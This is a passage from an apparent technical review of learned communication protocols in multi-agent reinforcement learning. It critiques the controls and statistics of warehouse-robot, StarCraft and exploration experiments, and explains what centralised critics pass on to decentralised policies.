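Since the prediction error may have nothing to do with the task, Lee and colleagues combine it with a reward-driven message made of bits. As in RIAL, the robot learns from reward which bits to send, and the same algorithm, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), trains both the bits and its movements. Let m_R(t) be the bits, R(t) the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards, and V(o(t)) the critic's estimate of that sum. A2C adjusts the policy π in proportion to

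∇ log π(a(t), m_R(t) | o(t)) · (R(t) − V(o(t)))

The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the chosen movement and bits more likely. The policy moves in that direction if the rewards exceed the critic's estimate and in the opposite direction if they fall short.

The reward split makes this a weak way of learning to inform a partner. If A's message helps B deliver a shelf, B receives 0.5 and A only 0.125. A's return also includes the rewards for its own deliveries, which vary for reasons unrelated to the bits it sent. A would need many episodes to detect that a bit was useful.

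(Reward isn't the only way to train a message. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later scheme that trains messages through inference about the state and compares it with agents that treat messages as actions.)

The combined scheme, UES+R, sends five reward-driven bits alongside five numbers from UES. The two parts could complement each other. Five bits can distinguish 32 situations, enough for a rough location, so A could use the bits to indicate an aisle and the UES numbers to indicate an obstacle. Lee and colleagues suggest more generally that UES conveys how the environment has changed, while the reward-driven part conveys which aspects of the new environment matter to the task. They did not examine the content of the messages, which they list as future work, so the only evidence for either explanation is the number of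 shelves the robots delivered.

### The warehouse experiment

Lee and colleagues compared five kinds of two-robot team. Four used independent A2C, in which each robot learns from its own observations with its own critic. One of these sent no messages, one sent ten reward-driven bits per step, one sent ten UES numbers, and one used the combined scheme. The fifth team used MAPPO and sent no messages.

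The obstacles moved every 1,000 steps. Each episode lasted 50 steps, so each layout stayed in place for 20 episodes. Each team encountered about 10,000 layouts over its ten million steps of training.

Fine-tuning in each changed warehouse lasted only ten batches. If the stated batch size of 10 refers to episodes, that is 5,000 steps, or 0.05% of the original training. The score is the cumulative average number of shelves delivered per episode, so it includes the first episodes after the change. Because fine-tuning was so short, the score probably depends mainly on how well the robots' existing policies worked in the new warehouse. Lee and colleagues report no separate test with frozen policies, so readers can't tell how much the fine-tuning added.

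The table gives the mean number of deliveries over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns show the mean in each changed warehouse divided by the mean in training.

| Team | Training | Goal-Shift | Shelf-Shift | Retained, Goal-Shift | Retained, Shelf-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 2.16 (0.12) | 2.04 (0.13) | 1.34 (0.04) | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Reward-driven | 2.12 (0.30) | 2.04 (0.14) | 1.33 (0.12) | 0.96 | 0.63 |
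| UES only | 2.21 (0.20) | 2.04 (0.25) | 1.25 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Combined (UES+R) | 2.51 (0.07) | 2.29 (0.07) | 1.45 (0.07) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MAPPO | 2.54 (0.49) | 2.45 (0.50) | 1.31 (0.22) | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Neither kind of message helped much on its own. The team with reward-driven messages performed almost the same as the team without messages in all three warehouses. The UES-only team made slightly more deliveries in training and slightly fewer under Shelf-Shift. This is a poor result for UES, which should detect Shelf-Shift easily because robots can see the shelves standing on tiles that used to be free.

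The combined team made more deliveries than the non-communicating team in every warehouse, leading by 0.35 in training, 0.25 under Goal-Shift and 0.11 under Shelf-Shift. These leads are about 5.6, 3.8 and 3 times their standard errors. Five runs per team is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all three leads.

### More deliveries, but no better retention

Lee and colleagues conclude that the combined messages noticeably improve robustness to distribution shift. The combined team delivered the most shelves under Shelf-Shift, but it retained only 0.58 of its training performance, compared with 0.62 for the team without messages. Under Goal-Shift, the combined team had the lowest retention of the five.

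Its lead shrank more than the harder task would explain. If Shelf-Shift had reduced every team's deliveries to 62% of their previous level, a lead of 0.35 would have become 0.22, but the actual lead was half that. As a percentage of the non-communicating team's deliveries, the lead fell from 16% in training to 8% under Shelf-Shift. If the messages were especially useful after a change, the lead should have grown or at least held steady.

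The messages may still help robots adapt to some changes. Obstacles in the training warehouse moved every 20 episodes, and warnings about them could have been useful, so part of the lead in training may reflect an ability to cope with changes of a familiar kind. Shelf-Shift may also give a team that is good at finding routes less chance to use that skill, because it encloses some shelves behind others, and no message can help a robot reach a shelf that has no free path to it.

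The retention figures are also flawed because they compare two different measures. The training column gives the highest performance each team reached, while the other columns give averages over the fine-tuning period. A peak tends to be higher than an average even if performance hasn't changed, and the gap tends to be larger for teams with more variable scores.

Goal-Shift gives some idea of how large this effect is. Even a team that ignored the extra goal tiles should have delivered about as many shelves as before, yet all five teams scored between 4% and 9% lower. Much of that drop may come from comparing a peak with an average. Because every score fell, there is also no clear sign that any team exploited the new tiles, which Lee and colleagues expected a robust team to do.

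The Goal-Shift and Shelf-Shift scores use the same measure, so dividing deliveries under Shelf-Shift by deliveries under Goal-Shift avoids the problem. The ratio was 0.66 for the team without messages, 0.65 with reward-driven messages, 0.61 with UES only, 0.63 with the combined scheme and 0.53 with MAPPO. The first four differ little, and the combined team still has no advantage in retention.

### Entropy and other differences between the teams

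The combined team differed from the other three A2C teams in its training objective as well as its messages. Lee and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.05 for the combined team and 0.01 for the others. This coefficient sets how much weight the objective gives to entropy, which measures how random a policy's choices are.

A higher coefficient rewards the policy for continuing to try different actions. This can help when rewards are rare, because a robot that settles too early on a mediocre routine may never find a better one. It could also help after a change, since a robot with more varied behaviour is more likely to find a new way around the shelves. A higher coefficient won't always improve performance, because random moves waste steps, but it could have produced some or all of the combined team's lead even if the robots had ignored every message.

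The benchmark results make this a serious possibility. When Papoudakis and colleagues tuned independent A2C for the warehouse, they tried entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 and chose the higher, so an even higher value might have worked better. The most useful additional control would be a team trained without messages at a coefficient of 0.05. If that team delivered about 2.5 shelves in training, the messages would not be needed to explain the result.

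Lee and colleagues may have tuned each team separately and found that 0.05 was the best setting for the combined one. Comparing every method at its best settings is reasonable if each gets a similar search. The paper describes no such search, so a reader can't check whether 0.05 was also tried for the other teams.

The UES-only team also used a learning rate of 0.001, twice that of the other A2C teams. The team that added reward-driven bits to UES therefore had half the learning rate and five times the entropy coefficient, so the improvement from 2.21 to 2.51 deliveries can't be attributed to the bits alone.

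These settings can matter a great deal in this warehouse. In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), agents with default settings learned nothing in two million steps. The paper also reports a return of 3.25 for QMIX in a small two-robot warehouse and at most 0.38 for IPPO, which is PPO with a separate critic for each agent. Papoudakis and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier version of that warehouse, with returns of 0.14 for QMIX and 20.22 for IPPO. The two studies also differed in how long they trained each algorithm, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal, but the ranking of methods in the warehouse can depend heavily on the experimental setup.

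Lee and colleagues gave every communicating team a ten-element message to make the comparison fair, but the combined team could still send more information per step than the reward-driven team. The reward-driven team sent ten bits, while the combined team sent five bits and five continuous values between 0 and 1, each of which can distinguish many more than two situations. A control that replaced the five UES values with other continuous values, such as a compressed version of the current observation, would show whether prediction errors are especially useful or whether any extra information would help as much. The compressed observation would also keep the sender's position, which subtraction tends to remove.

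It is also unclear whether a robot receives its own message. In the main description of the method, its policy receives only the other agents' messages, but the formal description in the appendix adds all agents' messages, including its own, to its next observation. If the appendix is correct, a robot using UES gets its own prediction error as an extra input, which might improve its actions even if no other robot receives the message. Disconnecting the channel between the robots while keeping this input would separate the benefit of the extra input from that of communication.

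Lee and colleagues published an extended version of the work in IEEE Access in 2026. Its abstract reports robust adaptation in "multi-agent cooperative tasks", in changing training environments and in unfamiliar ones. It doesn't name the tasks, mention any controls for entropy or message capacity, or give numerical results.

### The comparison with MAPPO

Lee and colleagues included MAPPO as an upper bound on what teams with decentralised training could achieve. The combined team averaged 2.51 deliveries in training, against 2.54 for MAPPO, and delivered more than MAPPO under Shelf-Shift. They infer from the Shelf-Shift result that sharing all agents' observations and training centrally "may not remedy the overfitting" to the training distribution.

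MAPPO's scores are too variable for firm conclusions. In training, it led the non-communicating team by only about 1.7 standard errors. Under Shelf-Shift, it delivered 0.14 fewer shelves than the combined team, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, and almost matched the non-communicating team. Under Goal-Shift, it had the highest mean, 2.45 against 2.29 for the combined team, but that difference is smaller than its standard error. Only the Shelf-Shift results support the inference about overfitting.

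The comparison also changes several things at once, since MAPPO has a centralised critic and uses Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) instead of A2C. A2C uses each batch of experience for only one round of updates. PPO can learn from the same batch several times because it limits how far an update can change the policy. Lee and colleagues list the learning rate and entropy coefficient for each A2C team but not for MAPPO.

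Papoudakis and colleagues tested all four combinations of algorithm and critic in a two-robot warehouse. The figures are the highest average returns over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Separate critics | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 8.18 ± 1.25 | 8.38 ± 2.59 |
| PPO | 20.22 ± 1.76 | 21.16 ± 1.50 |

Changing from A2C to PPO raised the return by 12 to 13 points, while centralising the critic raised it by less than one. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that two robots rarely block each other in the narrow passages, so a critic with information about both adds little. With four robots in the same small warehouse, centralising the critic raised the return more, from 26.34 to 32.50 with A2C and from 31.82 to 49.42 with PPO.

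These returns aren't comparable with the delivery counts of Lee and colleagues, because the benchmark used longer episodes, different rewards and no moving obstacles. MAPPO also had a much larger advantage over independent A2C in the benchmark, where its return was 2.6 times as high, than in the later experiment, where it delivered only 18% more shelves. But the benchmark results suggest that comparing MAPPO with independent A2C in a two-robot warehouse mostly measures the effect of PPO. MAPPO's weak result under Shelf-Shift could then reflect how PPO responds to ten batches of new experience. PPO limits each update, which might slow adaptation, but it also reuses each batch, which might speed adaptation up, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

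The term "upper bound" is misleading too. MAPPO's robots don't use the critic when they act, so a robot that receives messages may know more about the warehouse at a given moment than a MAPPO robot does. Robots that receive messages could therefore outperform MAPPO, but that result would not show how they compare with teams that share all their observations at execution.

A fairer test of the critic would compare independent A2C with its centralised version, MAA2C, which Papoudakis and colleagues describe as almost identical apart from the critic. Both teams would need the same entropy coefficient and learning rate. Each would preferably have four robots, since the critic had more effect in that setting. If the MAA2C team lost more of its performance under Shelf-Shift, the centralised critic would be the likely cause.

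Even then, a drop in deliveries would not by itself demonstrate overfitting, because Shelf-Shift makes the task harder for any team. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenters could train another MAPPO team in the Shelf-Shift warehouse from the start. If that team delivered about 2 shelves per episode, the original team's 1.31 would suggest that it relied on the old layout and had not yet adjusted. If the new team also delivered about 1.3, the harder warehouse would explain the drop.

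## Using a fixed protocol in environments not seen in training

The warehouse robots kept learning after each change, so their scores depend both on the messages they already used and on what they learned in the new warehouse. Freezing the protocol removes the effect of that later learning. If the team still performs well, either its old messages work in the new environment or it never depended much on them.

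Some experimenters freeze only the networks that produce and interpret messages, then train new policies to use them. Others also freeze the policies, which makes the test zero-shot. If new policies do better with the old protocol than without it, the messages carry something useful about the new environment, but the original policies might still fail there.

### Messages that describe the environment

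Training agents to communicate using the reward from one task favours messages that help with that task. If robots learned to communicate while carrying shelves, their training would give them no incentive to report spilled goods, even if their next job were to clean the floor. Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, proposed training the communication system once per environment, without any reward, so that teams could reuse it for every task there.

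In their system, every agent sends its observation to all the others. Each agent then passes all the observations through an encoder, which compresses them into a fixed-length list of numbers. During pre-training, a decoder reconstructs the observations from this list, and the researchers train both networks to reduce the reconstruction error. The training data come from agents that act at random for a million steps or, in the simpler of two simulators, from randomly sampled points in the observation space. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train policies that receive its output along with the agent's own observation.

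The agents send each other complete observations and learn only how to compress the ones they receive. The system is therefore closer to sharing observations at execution than to using learned messages in the usual sense.

Jayalath and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a good reconstruction is enough for good decisions. Let s be the true state, ŝ = s + ε the version that the encoder preserves, and V the value function, which gives the expected return from each state. If V never changes by more than K per unit of change in the state, then

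|V(s) − V(ŝ)| ≤ K·|ε|

With K = 2 and an error ε of 0.1, the two values differ by at most 0.2. Jayalath and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much return a team loses by acting on the approximation. But the inequality compares a single value function at two states. It doesn't account for the effects of the error leading the team to choose a wrong action and continue from a worse position. It also doesn't limit ε, which may grow when the environment differs from the pre-training data.

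The experiments used three tasks. In Circuit, two cooks move around a loop to reach pots and ingredients. In Discovery, four robots look for targets, and two of them must stand close to a target to score. In Pursuit-Evasion, robots with limited vision must find and surround a moving target. One control group did not communicate, and another used an encoder that had learned from reward on a related task, such as moving in a flock. All the teams trained new policies on the task itself, with five runs each.

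The team with the reward-free encoder earned the most in all three tasks, according to the published graphs. Neither control group learned much in Discovery, and in Circuit the team using the encoder from another task stayed close to its starting reward. The results support the idea that messages trained for one task transfer badly to another.

However, the change was mild for the encoder. Jayalath and colleagues define tasks as different objectives within one environment, and they adjusted the observations in Discovery to match the format of those in the flocking task. The rewards changed, but the encoder had never used rewards.

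In another experiment, the researchers pre-trained the encoder on groups of one, two and three robots, then trained policies for teams of four, five and ten in Discovery. The communicating teams outperformed the non-communicating ones at every size, but the lead was smaller with ten robots. As before, the encoder was frozen but the policies were new, so the experiment doesn't show that a team trained with three robots could add a fourth without more training.

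The frozen encoder can also flag unfamiliar input. Jayalath and colleagues set a threshold at three standard deviations above the average reconstruction error in pre-training. The error exceeded it for teams of four and five, and for a cooking team in which one agent received only random noise. Exceeding the threshold doesn't show that the input does any harm, since the teams of four and five still did better with the encoder than without communication.

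### Seeing farther, or less far, than in training

Smoke reduces how far a rescue robot can see, which is a change in its observation mechanism. None of the studies reviewed by Wibowo and colleagues had tested this kind of shift. In *TACTIC*, Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2025) pre-trained messages for such changes and then tested teams with frozen policies and communication networks.

The test environment was SMACv2, a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II in which unit types and starting positions vary between episodes. Teams of 5, 10 or 20 units fought on three maps, named Terran, Protoss and Zerg after the game's factions. A sight-range ratio multiplies each unit's normal sight range, so a unit at ratio 5 sees 25 times as far as one at ratio 0.2.

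Pre-training uses recorded battles without their rewards. One network encodes the full state of the battle from the viewpoint of a given agent. The researchers pick a sight range at random and hide everything beyond it. A message generator turns what each agent can still see into messages for the others, and an integrator combines an agent's own view with the messages it receives. The integrator's output should match the encoding of the full state, whatever the sight range.

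The networks learn this match by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related examples together and pushes those of unrelated ones apart. Related examples come from nearby moments in the same battle. Unrelated ones come from different battles or from moments far apart. For an example with representation z, the loss is

L = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(z·zₚ/v) / Σₐ exp(z·zₐ/v) ]

Here p runs over the set P of related examples, a runs over all the other examples in the batch, and v controls how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose there is one related example and one unrelated one, and v is 0.5. If z has a similarity of 0.9 with the related example and 0.1 with the unrelated one, the loss is about 0.18. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is about 1.78.

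Two more losses train the networks to form representations from which they can rebuild the state and predict what happens next. In tests on the Terran map with five agents, removing either loss made little difference, but removing both clearly reduced performance. Contrastive learning treats nearby moments as alike, so the additional losses may preserve details that it would discard. The quality of the recordings mattered little, since battles between units acting at random worked almost as well as those from the early stages of ordinary training.

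Yu and colleagues then froze the message generator and the integrator and trained policies with QMIX at a fixed ratio of 0.2, 1 or 5. They tested the frozen teams at ratios from 0.2 to 5, on the same map and with the same number of agents. They ran the same tests on QMIX without messages and on QMIX-Att, NDQ and TarMAC, which all use messages. Each result is an average over five runs.

On the Terran map with five agents, the TACTIC team trained at ratio 0.2 won 41% of its battles at ratio 5, while each of the four comparison teams won less than 10%. Yu and colleagues present most of the other results as heatmaps, in which the comparison teams do reasonably well only when the test range is close to the training range. With more agents, their win rates fall to zero in more of the tests.

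Yu and colleagues explain that the communicating systems rely on the sight range being the same in training and in use. If a team trains at ratio 0.2, distant units rarely appear in its observations, so training hardly adjusts how the message networks respond to them. At ratio 5, the observations contain much more information about distant units, and the networks may turn it into messages that the receivers have never encountered. The receivers' own observations are just as unfamiliar.

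Agents that train at ratio 5, by contrast, can see most of the battle for themselves, so a message about a unit's position adds little, and reward-driven training does little to encourage one. When the sight range shrinks to 0.2, the agents need messages they never learned to send. This explanation is an inference, because Yu and colleagues did not examine what the messages contained. QMIX without messages also failed, so unfamiliar observations alone can ruin a policy.

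TACTIC's advantage may simply come from pre-training at many randomly chosen sight ranges, since the comparison teams trained at only one. The test ranges were new to TACTIC's policies but probably not to its communication networks. The integrator also learned to produce similar outputs at different sight ranges, so the policies may have received familiar input even when the agents' views had changed. A QMIX team without messages might do much better after similar pre-training.

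The 41% result is also weak evidence that the messages help. At ratio 5, each agent sees far more, so it needs its teammates' reports less. The reverse test, from ratio 5 to 0.2, is more informative because each agent loses most of its view and has to rely on the others. Yu and colleagues say that TACTIC also outperformed the comparison teams in that direction, but they give no figures in the text. Pre-training another integrator on random sight ranges with all messages blanked out would show how much of the advantage comes from communication.

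### A protocol written by a language model

A protocol can also be ordinary computer code. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) used a large language model, GPT-4.1, to write a function that turns the agents' observations into messages. In this system, called LMAC, the language model receives a description of the task and of each entry in the state and the observations. It writes the code before the agents learn their policies, and the agents don't use the language model during play.

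The language model revises its first version twice. To guide the revisions, the researchers train a decoder to estimate the full state from an agent's observations, with and without the messages. An estimate counts as a success if its squared error is below a threshold. In an example from the paper, messages raised one agent's success rate from 38% to 98% for a scout's vertical position, but only from 52% to 64% for the scout's horizontal position. The first revision is meant to raise these success rates, and the second is meant to make them more equal across agents.

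LMAC only partly fits the definition of learned communication. The language model specifies what the agents send, as a human designer would, so reward never shapes the messages. The receivers learn from reward how to act on them, using a network that combines the messages with the receivers' own observations.

Bae and colleagues tested the finished protocol on a StarCraft II map where three Banelings, units that attack by exploding, must kill an enemy Hydralisk. A second enemy heals the Hydralisk, so the Banelings have to explode at almost the same moment. The messages include the enemy's position relative to the sender, the positions of visible teammates and a summary of recent movements. The researchers switched the starting positions in one test and reduced the agents' visibility in another.

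| Setting | Win rate (standard deviation) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | 75.2% (3.5) | |
| Switched starting positions | 73.4% (3.9) | 0.98 |
| Reduced visibility | 74.2% (4.1) | 0.99 |

With five runs per setting, both drops are smaller than their standard errors, so the experiment found no clear loss. The protocol may have kept working after the switch because relative positions mean the same thing wherever the units start.

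Other changes would probably break the protocol. In the code that Bae and colleagues print for another map, the function treats agent number 10 as the scout and reads the enemy's relative position from two fixed entries of the scout's observation. If the agents or the entries came in a different order, the function would send the wrong numbers, and it has no check for this.

Bae and colleagues don't make clear whether they kept the policies frozen. They write that they learned the protocol on the original map and then evaluated it in the modified settings. If they trained new policies in those settings, the results show that new teams can use the same protocol, and the small drops are less surprising. The experiment is a zero-shot test of the whole team only if the policies were frozen.

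The evidence from QMIX, the non-communicating control, is also limited. Bae and colleagues say that LMAC remained "far above QMIX" after both changes, but they give no win rate for QMIX in either modified setting, so readers can't calculate how much of its performance QMIX kept.

The evidence that message content matters is better on the original map. When the researchers replaced LMAC's messages but kept the rest of the system, the win rate fell from 75.2% to 23.5% with messages from SMS and to 16.6% with messages from TarMAC. They did not repeat this comparison after the changes.

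Bae and colleagues also tested LMAC on SMACv2, where its win rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher than that of QMIX without messages. These leads are about 2.3 to 3.6 times their standard errors. Communication did not always help, since TarMAC won fewer battles than QMIX on all three maps. The random units and positions in SMACv2 belong to the training distribution, like the moving obstacles in the warehouse, because the teams encountered the same kinds of variation in training. Bae and colleagues nevertheless describe them as severe distribution shifts.

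### Rewards for sharing maps

In the exploration experiments in *Investigating the Impact of Communication-Induced Action Space on Exploration of Unknown Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2024), the content of the messages is fixed and the robots learn when to send them. Four simulated robots map a grid of 50 by 50 cells with unknown obstacles. At each step, a robot can move in one of eight directions, stay where it is or communicate. A robot that communicates gives up the chance to move in that step and merges its map with those of the robots within range, including any it can reach through a chain of other robots.

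Calzolari and colleagues trained four teams with different rewards, then tested the trained policies on 100 random layouts. Every team could communicate. A layout counted as a success if the robots mapped at least 90% of its free cells.

| Reward | Information shared | Average steps | Successful layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 475.5 | 557 | 60% |
| Exploration plus a bonus for useful sharing | 489.7 | 487 | 64% |
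| Sharing bonus scaled by the previous step's discoveries | 0 | 511 | 79% |
| Larger sharing bonus, scaled by discoveries since the last contact | 574.4 | 454 | 86% |

Calzolari and colleagues conclude that including communication in the reward makes exploration more efficient. They call the team rewarded only for exploration the case without communication, but that team shared almost as much information as the team with the simple bonus. The experiment therefore compares rewards and has no control group that was unable to communicate.

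The team that shared nothing succeeded on 79% of the layouts, against 60% for the exploration-only team, so the improvement can't have come from messages during the test. Its robots also overlapped less in the areas they mapped, by the same amount as the two other teams with a sharing bonus. One possible reason for its success is that it spent every step exploring, while the exploration-only robots stopped to exchange maps.

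Robots earn the sharing bonus only when they share, so once this team had stopped communicating, its reward was the same as the exploration-only reward. The 19-point gap may come from what the robots learned earlier in training, or from chance differences between training runs. If chance can produce a gap that large, it could also explain much of the variation among the other teams. The gap is about three times its standard error if the 100 layouts are independent, but that calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of layouts, not for how much the result would vary if the researchers trained each team again.

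The most successful team had a very different reward, which makes its 86% hard to attribute to communication. If an exchange adds 90 cells to a robot's map while 1,500 cells are unknown, the simple bonus is 90 divided by 1,500, or 0.06. The formula for the most successful team instead divides 90 by 9, the largest number of cells a robot can discover in one step, and multiplies the result by at least 0.8, so the bonus is at least 8. Under either reward, a robot earns at most 1 per step for exploration. Calzolari and colleagues also removed two penalties for this team, one for moving near the edge of the map and one for discovering too few cells.

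A cleaner test would disable the communicate action for the trained team and rerun the team on the same 100 layouts. Any drop in success would show how much the robots relied on exchanging maps. Retraining a team with the same reward but no ability to communicate would show whether robots can learn to manage without it.

The test layouts were new, but Calzolari and colleagues generated them to resemble the training layouts, which also had varied obstacles and starting positions. Success on them shows that the robots did not merely memorise particular maps. It is weaker evidence that the robots could handle a change such as corridors much narrower than any in training.

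### One protocol for several tasks

Another way to make a protocol more general is to train it on several tasks at once. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses tasks that differ in the number of agents and in what the agents can observe and do. Its system, MCS, represents an observation as a list of objects, such as teammates and enemies. An encoder turns a list of any length into a message of ten numbers, and a second network combines any number of incoming messages. Another training objective encourages messages from which a separate network can predict the sender's action.

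Zhu and colleagues compared MCS with two multi-task methods without communication, DT2GS and RIT. The environments are StarCraft II battles, a football simulator and AliceBob, where an agent can collect a diamond only while another agent stands on the button of the same colour. The table gives average win rates over the tasks in each group, from six runs each (four for football).

| Group of tasks | MCS | DT2GS | RIT |
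|---|---|---|---|
| AliceBob, two agents | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| AliceBob, three agents | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Battles with Marines | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Battles with Stalkers and Zealots | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Football | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

MCS matched the better of the two silent methods, DT2GS and RIT, in two groups and beat both in the other three. Part of its lead may come from differences other than communication, because DT2GS and RIT are separate algorithms with their own network designs. Zhu and colleagues tested versions of MCS with parts removed, such as the filter that drops unimportant messages, but they reported no version without messages.

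Zhu and colleagues tested MCS only on the tasks it was trained on, so the results show that one protocol can serve several known tasks, but its performance on a new one is unknown. They could test this without redesigning the system, for example by training on three of the four two-agent AliceBob tasks and running the frozen team on the fourth. A version trained on the same three tasks without messages would be the natural control.

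### What the comparisons control for

The five studies tested different kinds of change, and only some compared communicating and non-communicating teams under the same one.

| Study | What changed | What stayed frozen | Team without messages under the same change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayalath and colleagues | Task; number of agents | Encoder only; new policies for each test | Yes, also with new policies | Higher returns with communication |
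| Yu and colleagues | Sight range | Communication networks and policies | Yes, but trained at a single sight range | 41% of battles won, against under 10% |
| Bae and colleagues | Starting positions; visibility | Message code; unclear for policies | Claimed, without figures | 75.2% before; 73.4% and 74.2% after |
| Calzolari and colleagues | Obstacle layout, similar to training | Policies | No, every team could communicate | 60% to 86% success, depending on the reward |
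| Zhu and colleagues | Nothing; same tasks as in training | Not applicable | No change to compare | Equal or higher average win rates than silent methods in most groups |

The evidence most strongly supports the limited claim that pre-training without rewards can produce a protocol that remains useful when the task, team size or sight range changes. Even for this claim, the comparisons do not rule out other explanations, because new policies could adapt to the encoder of Jayalath and colleagues, and TACTIC's communication networks had already been trained with varied sight ranges.

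Testing whether communication makes a team more robust requires scores with and without messages, both before and after the change. LMAC's protocol still worked after both changes on the Baneling map, but a team without messages might have kept an equally large share of its lower win rate. In that case, the messages would have improved performance in every setting without making the team more robust.

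## What a centralised critic passes on to the acting policies

The comparison by Lee and colleagues did not settle whether MAPPO's centralised critic helps or harms robots when their warehouse changes. The robots act without the critic, so the answer depends on how much of its information their policies learn during training.

### Two networks with different inputs

In *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, Ding, Lyu and colleagues describe centralised training with decentralised execution as using global information only in training. MAPPO is an example of this approach.

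Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, build MAPPO from two neural networks. (They are not the group behind TACTIC.) The actor network turns an agent's local observation, plus a memory of earlier ones, into a probability for each action. The critic network takes a description of the whole environment and estimates the future reward, V(s). The training algorithm compares this estimate with what happened next. In its simplest form, the comparison is

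A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that followed. A is called the advantage and, as in A2C, a positive value makes the action more likely. (MAPPO combines such estimates over several steps.) Giving the critic only the agent's local observation turns MAPPO into IPPO.

A centralised critic can be given a description of the whole environment in several forms. On StarCraft maps with many agents, joining all the local observations into one long input worked badly. The game's summary of the state worked better but left out details such as which actions an agent could take. Combining that summary with the agent's local observation worked best.

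Even with a good input, the centralised critic often made little difference. MAPPO and IPPO won about equally often on most StarCraft maps. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, MAPPO's critic also received the agent's own cards. MAPPO scored 23.89 and IPPO 24.00 with two players, but with five players MAPPO scored 23.04 and IPPO 20.75, so the extra information seems to have helped more in the larger team.

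Papoudakis and colleagues use the same division in the warehouse benchmark, giving the actors only local observations and conditioning MAPPO's critic on the state of the environment.

(The division disappears if local observations are complete. In the football simulator that Yu, Velu and colleagues used, every agent already observes the full state, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm.)

### Only an average reaches the actor

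Let o be the joint observation, a the joint action, and oᵢ and aᵢ the parts that belong to agent i. A basic actor-critic algorithm changes agent i's policy in the direction

E[ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · A(o, a) ]

The advantage depends on what all the agents observe and do. The gradient in front of it depends only on oᵢ and aᵢ. Consider all the training steps on which agent i had the same observation and took the same action. The gradient is identical on each of them, so the advantages can be averaged first without changing the result:

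E[ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · Ā(oᵢ, aᵢ) ], where Ā(oᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ A(o, a) | oᵢ, aᵢ ]

Ā is an average over everything the teammates observed and did on those steps, weighted by how often each combination occurred in training. The critic may have an accurate estimate for every combination of observations, but the actor learns from only one average for each pairing of its own observation and action. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for agents with memory, where a history of observations and actions replaces oᵢ.

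MAPPO departs slightly from this formula because PPO reuses each batch and limits its updates, which can alter the average after the first update. But MAPPO's actor still receives only oᵢ and its own memory as input, so it can't respond to a difference that appears only in a teammate's observation.

### An aisle that is usually clear

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot stands at the entrance to an aisle and can't see whether an obstacle blocks the far end, but its partner can. The reward for entering is +1 if the aisle is clear and −1 if it is blocked. The reward for waiting is 0.

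In training, the aisle is blocked 10% of the time, so entering is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average. The centralised critic receives the partner's observation and learns that entering is worth 1 when the aisle is clear and −1 when it is blocked. The actor can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns from the average and always enters.

After training, the aisle is blocked 70% of the time. Entering is now worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, but the view from the entrance is the same as before, so the robot keeps entering until it relearns.

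| | 10% blocked | 70% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Enter only if the partner reports a clear aisle | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A smaller rise in how often the aisle is blocked, from 10% to 40%, would lower the robot's reward to 0.2 but would not make its policy wrong, because entering remains the better choice until the aisle is blocked half the time.

The last row also matters for learned messages. During training, a report from the partner raises the average reward by only 0.1, so the reward only weakly favours learning to send one. After the change, the same report would turn a loss of 0.4 into a gain of 0.3.

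A robot with a memory might do better than the table suggests. If it has found the aisle blocked three times in a row, it could start to wait. But it would have to learn to do this in training, where it would have little opportunity if obstacles came and went at random, because past blockages would then predict nothing.

A critic that received only the robot's own observation would learn the value 0.8 directly and train the same policy, so the centralised critic did not cause this failure. The example supports Lee and colleagues' doubt that centralised training cures overfitting, but it gives no reason to think that a centralised critic makes overfitting worse.

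### Centralised and separate critics compared

The equivalence in the aisle is an instance of a general theorem. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that a centralised critic and separate critics give decentralised policies the same expected gradient. The proof assumes that both kinds of critic receive histories of observations and have converged to the true values of the current policies. Lyu and colleagues call the convergence assumption unrealistic because the policies keep changing while the critics learn.

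The Climb Game illustrates the theorem. Two agents each choose one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. They receive 11 if both choose the first action, −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second, 0 if one chooses the first and the other the third, and 5 if both choose the third. When the agents choose at random, the first action has an expected reward of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, for each agent. The third has an expected reward of about 3.7 for one agent and 1.7 for the other.

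Both agents therefore drift towards the third action. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the teams settled on actions that earn a reward of 5. The centralised critic can represent the value of 11 for the best pair of actions, but each actor learns from an average in which the −30 outweighs the 11. A single controller that chose both actions found the best pair. Lyu and colleagues (2024) describe such a controller as an upper bound for decentralised teams.

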